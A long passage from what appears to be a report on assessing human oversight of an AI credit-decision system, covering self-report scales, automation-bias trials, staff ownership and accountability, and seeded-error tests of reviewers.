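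SIPA comes close to measuring what a reviewer needs for the comparing step, but it records whether she feels she understands the system, not whether she does. A reviewer who wrongly believes that the system counts payslips could give it the highest rating for predictability until she sees it fail to count them.

The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) is much broader. Carolus, Koch and colleagues (*MAILS*, 2023) tested its structure on 300 German-speaking adults, 178 of whom used AI at work. Its facets include using, understanding and detecting AI, and considering its ethics. It treats the ability to create AI as a separate construct, and adds psychological competencies such as solving problems with AI and resisting its persuasion. Assessors can use these modules separately, so the number of items depends on which ones they choose. For branch A, the facets on understanding AI and resisting its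 persuasion would be worth considering, but the one on creating AI would not.

MAILS measures how competent people think they are with AI in general. It cannot show whether a reviewer knows how this credit system handles a missing bank statement. A short test with right and wrong answers would measure that better.

### The scale closest to critical engagement

The most relevant recent instrument is a 13-item scale by Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. People rate themselves from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

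- verification (five items), such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable";
- motivation to understand AI (four items), such as trying to understand why it makes certain recommendations;
- reflection on responsible AI (four items), such as thinking about its effect on the environment.

The total score is the average of the three subscale scores. Lau and colleagues started with 90 items and five intended dimensions, but two of these, scepticism and openness, did not emerge as separate factors. The researchers dropped an item about staying sceptical until sure that information is accurate, because it overlapped with more than one factor.

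The validation was more extensive than most, involving 1,341 people over several studies. Answers to the items were consistent with one another (alpha was 0.88 in one sample and 0.92 in another). When students and other young adults in Singapore filled in the scale twice, their totals correlated at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. This reliability is good enough for comparing large groups but poor for tracking one person. With a correlation of 0.65, a reviewer's score would have to change by about 1.6 standard deviations before an assessor could be fairly confident that the change was more than noise.

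Lau and colleagues also compared people's scores on the scale with their performance. They asked 191 American adults to judge twelve statements, half of them true, that a chatbot presented. Each statement came with a link to a relevant page, an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. People who scored one point higher on the scale were about 7 percentage points more accurate, which is less than one extra correct answer out of twelve. The score explained about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The relationship is real, but an assessor who used questionnaire scores to pick out the best checkers would often pick the wrong people.

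High scorers' advantage was largest where the chatbot gave no usable evidence. Lau and colleagues take this to mean that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. It might also mean that they knew more, or were more willing to commit to an answer, because the task counted "unsure" as wrong. For a credit reviewer, "unsure" may be the best answer, provided she then asks someone.

Several items would need changes to suit branch A. A credit recommendation has no "sources" in the sense that a chatbot's answer does, and a reviewer's views on AI and the environment do not affect whether she opens a payslip. The lender could use the five verification items on their own and report them separately, but it would need to validate any new wording. *Perceived System Predictability* similarly warns that, when researchers write questions for a single study, asking people how well they could predict a system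 does not necessarily measure how predictable they find it.

| Scale | Items | Validation sample | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale, also called TPA | 12, or 3 in the short form | 1,485 observers; two samples of 270 readers for the full scale | Whether the trust is justified; whether people check |
| TAI | 8 | The same 1,485 observers | Most of distrust; whether people check |
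| SIPA | 6 or 9, depending on the version | 317 and 230 | Whether the user's understanding is correct |
| MAILS | Depends on the modules used | 300 German-speaking adults | Tested knowledge; the particular AI system |
| Critical thinking in AI use | 13 | 1,341 people in total | Checking as part of a job; recommendations that are not chatbot text |

### What predicts scrutiny

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed knowledge workers in 2025 about how they used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

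People in that survey reported their own confidence and thinking, and the survey could not show that one caused the other. They may have felt confident in the AI on easy tasks, where less checking was reasonable. Still, the lender could easily look into how confident its reviewers are in their own ability. Branch A's reviewers are junior, and if they doubt that they could judge an application without the system, they may also doubt themselves when they disagree with it.

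Personality seems only weakly related to how much people say they check what AI produces. In one of Lau and colleagues' samples, scores on their scale correlated at 0.24 with openness, 0.21 with extraversion and 0.07 with conscientiousness. People who used AI more often also scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.26). Because the scale relies on self-reports, this does not show that frequent users check more. But a lender has little reason, based on these results, to choose overseers with a personality test.

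*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people were especially likely to skip independent verification under cognitive load. It also cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues of how automation bias arises with clinical decision support systems and what reduces it.

A newer experiment with pathologists complicates the part about time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put the frequency of automation bias at about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though the researchers caution that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect. It did appear to make the bias more severe, as people under pressure moved closer to the AI's wrong answer. An assessor at branch A should therefore check both how often a reviewer confirms and how far her judgement shifts towards the system on busy days.

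### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Long before language models existed, researchers knew that people follow faulty automated advice. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described how people over-use and under-use automation. More recently, *AI Consilium* (2026) reports, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations and found that the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, even with visual explanations. Organisations still need to find out whether trained professionals do better when they know that the AI can be wrong and are free to ignore it.

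Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify*, registered a randomised trial of whether physicians examine what an AI produces. The results appeared in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult both ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

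Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set also lowered the accuracy of first-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

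The preprint attributes the difference to automation bias, but the design does not fully support that. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap in the three altered cases combines the benefit of correct advice to one group with the harm of wrong advice to the other. Even physicians who ignored the flawed advice might have scored lower than colleagues who received correct advice. Twenty hours of training did not bring physicians with flawed advice up to the level of those with sound advice, which should worry a lender that relies on a one-day course. However, the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless.

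A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy, averaged from three different language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

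The traffic light helps with the noticing step, and a similar cue could help branch A. But it also changes what an assessment measures, because reviewers who do well with the light on may be responding to its colour and would be no better prepared for an error the light missed. If the lender adopted such a cue, an assessor should test reviewers with and without it, and include some cases where the cue is wrong.

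Other results look more reassuring, partly because of how researchers count. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a paper by the model's developers, reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI assistance. Only 12 of these (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI prediction. But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, and the rate among those was 10%. An assessor who wants to know how well people resist wrong advice should divide by the number of wrong outputs, because dividing by all outputs mostly measures how accurate the AI is.

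Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and several of the experiments used written cases. Physicians diagnosing fictitious patients have no other patients waiting and no manager tracking how many cases they finish, so the trials may understate the problem at branch A. But a wrong diagnosis can be very hard to recognise, whereas a payslip that shows a salary plainly contradicts "no income". The European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending professionals is closer to the lender's situation, and its participants also followed the worse advice as readily as the better advice.

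### Why reviewers cannot report what they missed

Suppose one of branch A's reviewers handled ten wrong recommendations last month and caught four. The other six looked to her like correct declines, so she doesn't know she missed any. Asked on a questionnaire how often she catches the system's errors, she can honestly answer "always". Her colleague caught eight and later learned from a customer complaint that she had missed one, so she answers "usually". Although both answer honestly, the questionnaire ranks them in the wrong order.

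This differs from the problem with questions about fear, where people know the answer but may hide it. Anonymity would not help here, because the reviewer does not know the answer. Reviewers may also exaggerate. Lau and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between their scale and a tendency to give socially desirable answers, but their participants were answering an online survey for researchers. A reviewer whose employer runs the survey has more reason to claim to be careful.

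Carolus and colleagues accept that tests tend to be more objective than questionnaires and that observation tends to be more valid. They still defend self-report, because psychological theory and some evidence suggest that people's belief in their own ability affects whether they intend to do something. On this argument, a reviewer who thinks she cannot judge the system's output is less likely to try. That is a good reason to ask about confidence, as long as nobody treats the answer as a measure of skill.

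Self-reports are also useful for learning about working conditions. A reviewer does not know which errors she missed, but she knows if she had to rush, could not open a document, or stops reading explanations after lunch. *Assessing human factors in AI adoption by employees*, by Azzini, Baroni and Celino, includes the NASA Task Load Index, an established workload questionnaire, in a set of scales for employees who use AI. The index covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and perceived performance. If four reviewers all report severe time pressure, the lender has a likely cause of missed errors before anyone has counted them.

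Low scores are again more informative than high ones. If all four reviewers give the system low scores on SIPA, the screen probably hides something they need. If all four give it high scores, they may understand the system, or they may not have seen the cases that would surprise them.

As with questions about fear, it helps to ask about particular occasions. An assessor could ask each reviewer:

- Which documents did you open for the last recommendation you confirmed?
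- What information did you want this week and could not get?
- Which check do you drop first on a busy afternoon?
- What kind of application makes you slow down, and why?
- When did a document last change your mind about a recommendation?

The fourth question is partly a test, since a reviewer who never mentions missing documents may not know about the system's main weakness. The assessor can check the answer to the first question against logs. To learn whether reviewers catch errors, the assessor has to plant some and see who finds them.

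### Judging one's own judgement

A reviewer who cannot catch every error can still protect applicants if she knows which of her decisions may be wrong and asks for help with those. Psychologists call the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking metacognition. In *Metacognitive Readiness as a Missing Variable in AI Governance*, Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud argues that regulators should make it a qualification for overseeing AI. She thinks current rules specify what AI systems must explain but don't require that the people who receive the explanations be able to evaluate them. She wants criteria for each field and role that cover how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, how well they resist automation bias, and whether they detect errors.

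Chraibi Kaadoud treats metacognition as a skill that varies with context, training and workload, and explicitly says it does not measure intelligence or worth. An experienced surgeon may judge her own reliability well in surgery but badly when using an unfamiliar AI system. A general test of self-awareness would therefore be of little use to the lender, and an assessor would have to use credit files.

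The essay makes an argument but offers no instrument or data. It cites experiments in which explanations failed to improve people's decisions, and concludes that metacognitive readiness accounts for this. Poor explanations, lack of time or lack of subject knowledge could also account for it. The proposal would be more convincing if a study showed that overseers with better self-knowledge caught more errors than colleagues with equal subject knowledge.

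Measuring the basic skill is fairly simple, though. Suppose three of branch A's reviewers each judge 20 past applications whose correct outcome the lender knows. After each one, they state how likely they are to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Each reviewer gets 14 right, an accuracy of 70%.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Correct | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
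| First | 90% on ten files, 50% on ten | 9 of the first ten, 5 of the others | 70% | 0.17 |
| Second | 90% on all twenty | 14 of 20 | 90% | 0.25 |
| Third | 70% on all twenty | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.21 |

The Brier score is a standard measure of such ratings. For each file, the assessor takes the stated confidence as a decimal, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares over all files, and lower is better. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so the second reviewer's ratings are no better than that.

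The third reviewer's average confidence matches her accuracy exactly, but her ratings do not help anyone find her mistakes. If the first reviewer sent a colleague the ten files she was unsure about, the colleague would see five of her six errors. An assessor who looked only at average confidence would rate these two reviewers equally.

Reviewers could rate their confidence before and after seeing the system's recommendation. If a reviewer's confidence rises by the same amount whether the recommendation is right or wrong, she is probably treating the system's agreement as proof. That would be a more direct sign of automation bias than anything she could report about herself in a questionnaire.

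Twenty files are too few to judge a reviewer, because an accuracy of 70% on 20 files has a margin of error of about 20 points. The second reviewer's apparent overconfidence might be mostly bad luck. The lender would need several times as many files per reviewer, perhaps spread over months, and would have to keep the ratings out of performance appraisals.

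## Measuring whether staff take ownership of the decision

A reviewer may notice that a recommendation is wrong and still confirm it, because she thinks the decision belongs to the system or her manager. Managers often respond by urging staff to "take ownership". This advice is hard to follow, and it is harder to measure whether staff have followed it, because people use "ownership" to mean at least four different things.

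### Four things called ownership

A reviewer can be named as responsible for a decision, have authority to change it, expect to justify it to someone (which psychologists call felt accountability), or feel that it is her own (psychological ownership). The first two are facts about the lender, so an assessor can check them with records and a trial override, but the assessor has to ask the reviewer about the other two because they are states of mind.

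Suppose that branch A's four reviewers are called Ana, Beth, Carla and Dina, and that each has only one of the four.

| Reviewer | What she has | Her situation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her name on the decision | The software prints her name on every decline letter, but an overnight process cancels her overrides. Nobody asks for her reasons, and she regards the declines as the computer's. |
| Beth | Authority | Her overrides take effect, but the letters carry only the branch's name. Nobody has ever asked her about a decision, and she feels that she just passes on the system's answers. |
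| Carla | Felt accountability | She takes calls from declined applicants and has to explain decisions that she cannot change, that a manager signed, and that she does not regard as hers. |
| Dina | Psychological ownership | She helped a shopkeeper prepare his application and feels that the outcome is hers, but a colleague is handling the file and nobody will ask Dina about it. |

Giving all four the same course on taking responsibility would not help Ana or Carla, who need an override that works. Beth might benefit more from a colleague who regularly asks about her reasons. Instruments often fail to separate these problems. The Human Authority Index, for example, uses one question to ask both whether a named person owns the outcome, which is a fact about the records, and whether that person knows it, which is a fact about the person.

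Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes real employees in Carla's position. They were loan officers at a large German bank that researchers followed from 2019 to 2025. An AI system made all the loan approval decisions, and the officers could not override it but had to justify its decisions to customers. The system gave them a few bullet points, such as "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans. Many officers could not make sense of these but were afraid that admitting it would make them look less expert. They gave familiar reasons instead, such as a weak credit history, even when the AI had not used them. Some customers noticed the confusion and moved to another bank.

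This case covers only one bank, and the article is the researchers' own short account of it. But it should make an assessor wary of treating a fluent explanation as evidence of ownership. The officers explained decisions fluently because they had to say something, and the reasons they gave were not the real ones.

Costello, Down and Mehta also varied lenders' authority while keeping everything else the same. Working with a credit scoring company, they gave a randomly chosen half of its lenders a slider for adjusting the machine-generated score. The adjustments predicted how the lenders' portfolios later performed, so the lenders seem to have had information that the model lacked. But for borrowers in a group traditionally classified as opaque, lenders without the slider predicted credit risk just as well. Authority to change a score is therefore useful for some borrowers and not others, and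 having it is little evidence of whether a lender feels answerable for the result.

### How a sense of ownership develops

Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2001) set out the main theory of psychological ownership at work in *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations*. They argued that employees can come to feel ownership of an organisation and many things within it. An earlier working paper by Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, defines psychological ownership as the state of feeling that something, or a piece of it, is "theirs". It proposes three routes to that state: controlling the thing, coming to know it closely, and investing oneself in it. An AI system that drafts the decision could weaken all three.

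People gain control through autonomy and taking part in decisions. Centralised power and formal rules reduce it, because people learn that they have no authority to shape anything. Reviewers at branch A used to reach decisions themselves, but since the credit system was introduced they respond to its decisions, and the easiest response is to click "confirm".

People come to know something closely by working with it for a long time. The working paper takes an example from the philosopher Simone Weil, in which a gardener who has worked a garden for long enough comes to feel that it belongs to him. A reviewer who used to read the whole application, and sometimes rang the applicant, might come to know a case this closely. If she sees just a score and three reasons, she knows only the system's summary of the case.

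Investment of the self means putting in time, ideas and effort. Pierce and colleagues suggest that creating something is perhaps the most powerful form, and that routine, standardised jobs leave little room for it. A reviewer creates something when she writes a two-page assessment, but not when she confirms a draft, even if she reads it carefully.

Applying the theory to AI is an inference, because the theory is older than such systems and the working paper offers propositions for others to test. The lender could test it with a small experiment. Each reviewer would decide ten applications alone and ten using the system's drafts, assigned at random, and answer the same questions about ownership after each. If a reviewer's ratings are clearly lower for the drafted files, the lender's design of the job is probably part of the cause. If they are equally low for both, the assessor should look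 for other causes, such as targets.

Close knowledge of a case also seems to affect how much a person can add to the AI's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed loans from a financial technology company whose loan officers made the final decisions after seeing an AI model's recommendations. The officers added more to the profits that the recommendations alone would have earned when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to express as numbers. A lender that moves reviewers further from applicants may therefore reduce both their sense of ownership and the benefit of having them review loans.

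Staff can feel too much ownership. According to the working paper, a manager can feel so strongly that the organisation is hers that she will not share information or decisions. At branch A, a reviewer who feels too much ownership might refuse a second opinion, or change a sound recommendation to make it more her own.

### Scales for ownership and accountability

Van Dyne and Pierce published the best-known scale of psychological ownership in 2004. It has seven items about the employer, such as "This is MY organization". They tested it on more than 800 employees in three field samples, and also had managers and colleagues report on employees' behaviour. People with higher scores were more committed and satisfied, and helped more beyond their formal duties. They also performed better, but adding the scale to measures of commitment and job satisfaction did not improve predictions of performance.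 These results therefore do not justify expecting high scorers to catch more of an AI system's errors.

The scale also measures whether people feel ownership of the organization rather than of a particular decision. Someone who has worked for the lender for twenty years may feel that the company is hers without feeling that any decision to decline a loan is hers. An assessor would have to replace "organization" in the items with the decision, then check the new items in the same way as reworded items on psychological safety.

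Researchers often measure felt accountability with an eight-item scale by Hochwarter and colleagues. Its items cover whether people often have to explain why they do things at work, whether top management holds them accountable for all their decisions, and whether colleagues scrutinise their efforts. Other items cover how much the work group's success depends on the respondent, which is closer to importance than to accountability. A junior reviewer could expect to be questioned about every file and still disagree that her team's success depends on her.

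Neither scale mentions AI, but Skitka, *Automation*, a report for NASA on how people use automated aids, includes two items that come closer. Students who had flown a simulated aircraft rated whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for two of their tasks. Answers to the two items were extremely consistent (alpha was 0.96), which is unsurprising because the wording was nearly identical. At branch A, an adapted item might read "The credit system takes responsibility for declines off me".

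An assessor could cover the four parts separately like this:

| Part | How to find out at branch A |
|---|---|
| Named as responsible | Look at whose name is on the file and the letter, then ask the reviewer whose name she thinks is there |
| Authority | Make a trial override and follow it to the applicant's letter |
| Felt accountability | "I expect someone to ask me why I confirmed a recommendation"; "I expect someone to ask me why I overrode one" |
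| Psychological ownership | "The decisions I confirm feel like my own decisions" |

### Whom people hold responsible when AI is involved

Two research teams measured responsibility in work with AI in 2026, and at first sight their results conflict.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft. In an experiment, the managers checked five documents that contained errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an "AI employee" had, and others that a human employee had. The managers also reported whom they held accountable for the work.

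The label had no significant average effect on any of the main outcomes, but it did matter among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts. When these managers thought the documents came from an AI employee rather than an AI tool, they assigned about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. They also caught fewer errors (down 7 points from about 44%) and asked for additional review more often. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

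This result comes from only the 23% of managers who worked at such companies, about 290 people divided among three labels. These companies also differed from the others in size and enthusiasm for AI. The experiment also can't show that managers caught fewer errors because they felt less accountable, since the label may have affected each separately. Still, branch A would lose nothing by not calling the credit system a colleague.

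In the other project, people shifted responsibility towards the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 participants. They described a two-member bank team that processed loan applications and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. It was unclear which member had caused it. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when participants imagined that they were the human. They seemed to reason that the AI had less autonomy, so the person must have had more of a choice.

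Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, whereas Wiles and colleagues found a shift between two labels for an AI. People might well blame themselves more when working with an AI than with a human colleague, and still blame themselves less once their employer gives the AI a job title.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, and their participants read about an imaginary mistake instead of making a real one. Still, participants accepted responsibility when nothing in the story suggested that they were at fault. Felt responsibility seemed to follow control in the drone study *Don't blame me* but not in these studies, so an assessor cannot infer one from the other.

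Observers may also judge people more harshly than those people judge themselves. In the fourth study, participants who judged someone else working with an AI gave that person 64 points of responsibility, while those who imagined themselves in the role gave themselves 56. If branch A's senior staff judge a reviewer's mistake the same way, they will hold her more responsible than she holds herself.

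### Why it matters what people answer for

Accountability can make people more careful. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and the half who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more. But sharing with an AI agent is different from checking it, and the best-known evidence on checking comes from simulated flights.

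In one study in Skitka's report for NASA, students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events, but it gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unprompted events (omission errors), while students without any aid missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

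In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces omission and commission errors. They told some students that they would have to answer for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer of these errors than students who were not accountable. Making students answer for their speed of response, or for how well they tracked the target, did not reduce these errors. So holding people accountable can fail to make them more careful with an automated aid if they are accountable for something else.

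Professionals may react differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which they could make the same two kinds of error. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were better at checking the automation. The pilots may already have felt so accountable in their jobs that an experimenter's instruction added little. However, the researchers found the link with felt accountability only in a later analysis, and pilots may have described themselves as accountable because they checked the automation carefully.

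In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify a decision to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy and how the decision was reached, and whose own opinion they do not know. People who do know that person's opinion tend to adopt it. If branch A's reviewers think that senior staff want them to agree with the credit system, greater accountability could make them agree with it more.

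Branch A has a less obvious version of the same problem. Reviewers there have to write down their reasons only when they override a recommendation, so they are accountable for disagreeing with the system but not for agreeing with it. The table above therefore has separate items on felt accountability for confirming and for overriding. If reviewers score 4.5 out of 5 for overrides and 1.5 for confirmations, an average of 3 would hide the difference. The lender could reduce this gap by asking for reasons on a random sample of confirmations.

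Staff also learn from their targets what they are accountable for. In an experiment with loan officers at an Indian bank, Cole, Kanz and Klapper found that officers approved more applications when the bank rewarded them for the volume of loans. Branch A ranks its reviewers by the number of files they close each day. If checking the payslips adds five minutes to each decline, a reviewer with 30 declines a day needs another two and a half hours, and the ranking will show only that she has become slower. When assessors ask about accountability, they should therefore also ask what the person is accountable for, and compare the answer with the figures that managers actually look at.

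### The moral crumple zone

So far, this suggests that an organisation should make its overseers more accountable, provided that they answer for accuracy. Jauhiainen (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, a bachelor's thesis based on a literature review. She argues that accountability improves people's performance and how they process information, and that deployers can use it to make oversight effective.

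The main objection is that accountability may fall on someone who could not have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may be blamed despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

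If branch A's update causes hundreds of wrong declines, the lender could point to Ana's name on each letter and say that a human reviewed every case. That would be true, even though her overrides never took effect. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, says that an employee facing a long queue of unexplained recommendations may only be taking the blame for choices she cannot realistically challenge.

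Laux (2023) reports in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that Ben Green surveyed policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 critique. Green concluded from the empirical research that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. They rely on algorithms both too much and too little, and are poor at judging how accurate the algorithms' predictions are. Green adds that the policies can do harm, because they give a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability for them. He argues that institutions should justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they rely on that oversight.

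One reply is that a reviewer's ownership of a decision is legitimate only to the extent that the reviewer has matching authority, time and information. Sterz and colleagues take a similar view of moral responsibility. ITPro quotes Wilczek applying a similar idea to companies: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On her account, an executive who approves an AI agent's role is responsible for that design, and an employee who reviews one exception is responsible for the decision the employee can actually make.

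The reply deals well with Elish's objection, since a reviewer who could have changed the outcome is not merely absorbing someone else's blame. It deals less well with Green's, because Branch A could give its reviewers all the authority, information and time they need, and they might still fail to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Matching responsibility to control makes it fair to hold reviewers to account, but does not show that they can judge the recommendations well.

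Some people would also object that the reply excuses overseers too easily. If Ana knows that the overnight process cancels her overrides and she tells nobody, she seems to bear some responsibility, unless she had reason to fear the consequences of speaking up. But responsibility for failing to report a defect is much smaller than responsibility for every decline with her name on it.

### Scoring responsibility and control separately

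The reply suggests that the assessor should score how responsible reviewers feel separately from how much control they have.

Only the reviewers can report how responsible they feel. The assessor could ask them to rate a few statements from 1 to 5, such as "If I confirm a decline that turns out to be wrong, I am responsible for it". The assessor can then convert the average to a scale of 0 to 100 by subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100, so an average of 4.4 becomes 85.

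Control should not come from the reviewers' opinions, because a reviewer who does not know about the overnight process will report control that she lacks. Laux's idea of counterfactual influence is a better basis. An overseer has it if her involvement could have made the AI's initial output turn out differently. The assessor can take 40 recent recommendations to decline and check three things for each:

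- Would an override have taken effect before the letter went out?
- Did the reviewer have as much time as an experienced colleague needs for an unhurried check?
- Could she open the documents that she needed to judge the recommendation?

Suppose that, out of 40 files, an override would have worked on 36, the reviewer had enough time on 22, and the documents were available on 30. All three were true of only 14 files, so control is 35%. Averaging the three percentages (90%, 55% and 75%) would give 73%, which is misleading because a reviewer who has the documents but no time to open them has no control over that file.

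The two scores do not share a unit, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. It would also give the same answer, zero, for a branch that scored 90 on both and a branch that scored 20 on both. The assessor should instead decide in advance what counts as high and low, and read the scores as a pair:

| Felt responsibility | Actual control | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Responsibility fits the job. The assessor can go on to test whether reviewers catch errors. |
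| High | Low | Reviewers are carrying responsibility for outcomes they cannot change. This is a finding against the organisation. |
| Low | High | Reviewers have the means to intervene but do not regard the decision as theirs. Targets, the way managers describe the AI, or a lack of interest in reviewers' reasons may explain it. |
| Low | Low | Reviewers see their situation accurately. The lender should give them control before it asks them to feel responsible. |

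Branch A has high responsibility (85) and low control (35), so conscientious people are answering for decisions they mostly could not have changed. On a conventional staff survey, the 85 would look like good news, and the lender might cite it as evidence of a healthy culture. If control is low because reviewers lack authority or support, that would also be a problem under Article 26(2), however responsible they feel.

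To make the two scores match, the lender has to give reviewers more control by making their overrides take effect, allowing enough time for each file and showing them the documents. It could also make the scores match by telling reviewers to feel less responsible, but the same applicants would be wrongly declined and fewer people would worry about it. Until reviewers have that control, the lender should not use the name on a file as evidence against the person who confirmed it.

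## Checking survey answers against what reviewers do

Branch A's reviewers may say they examine every recommendation and feel responsible for the result, but the lender still has to find out whether they catch errors. It can check documents or run a test, and Langer, Lazar and Baum describe both approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist might cover whether someone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI outputs too much. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time, and researchers would record whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode outputs correctly.

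A test gives better evidence than a checklist but takes far more resources. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that designing a test and interpreting its results takes expertise, and that the results may not apply in another setting. It is also unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every system update or change of staff. They suggest combining the two approaches, with a test wherever the checklist results are unclear. But even clear checklist results can be a poor guide to performance, so it would be safer to test wherever a missed error could seriously harm someone, as a wrongly declined loan can.

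### Deciding what counts as effective

The AI Act sets no pass mark for oversight tests. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that, without concrete standards, virtually any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation could always argue afterwards that it had chosen the best possible one.

Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they correct bad outputs and trust good ones well enough that people and AI together do better than either alone. Branch A might handle a system outage well and still miss errors every day. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe oversight as effective when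 it reliably reduces the risks of using AI. These definitions help an assessor decide what to count, but they don't set a threshold for how much is enough.

The lender therefore has to choose its own minimum standard, and it should write this down before the test so that it cannot adjust the figures to fit the result. It might require reviewers to catch at least 80% of wrong declines where a payslip contradicts the system, and to override no more than 5% of sound recommendations. Other figures could be reasonable, since the choice depends on how the lender weighs harm to applicants against its own costs.

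### Running a seeded-error test

A study of breast cancer screening is a good model for planting known errors in ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months.

The assessor first has to choose realistic errors. Complaints, successful appeals and the provider's notes on past updates are good sources. The errors should include omissions as well as mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, observes that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against the record, but nothing in a draft points to an authority that the AI missed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Seven of the errors were missed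 by every system, and all seven were deletions. People might do better than those systems, but an assessor who plants only visible mistakes will probably make the test too easy. At branch A, a reviewer can see that an income figure differs from the payslip, but she has to read the application herself to discover that the system ignored a second income.

The assessor also needs to know the correct answers. Evans and colleagues used cancers confirmed by biopsy, and normal cases in which the woman stayed free of cancer for at least two more years. Lenders rarely have such certainty. Two experienced lenders could judge each file separately, without seeing the recommendation, and the assessor could discard any file on which they disagreed. The two lenders would also have to check the recommendations assumed to be sound. If the system is normally wrong in 2% of cases, about four of 180 such recommendations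 will be wrong, and reviewers who correct them would wrongly lose marks.

Seeded files have to look like all the others. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and identity numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising one. All the radiologists had consented in writing, so they knew about the study but not which cases belonged to it. Branch A could likewise tell its reviewers that some files over the next few months will be tests. This may make them more careful and so slightly inflate the results. But testing them secretly could make them distrust the assessor and stop answering the survey honestly.

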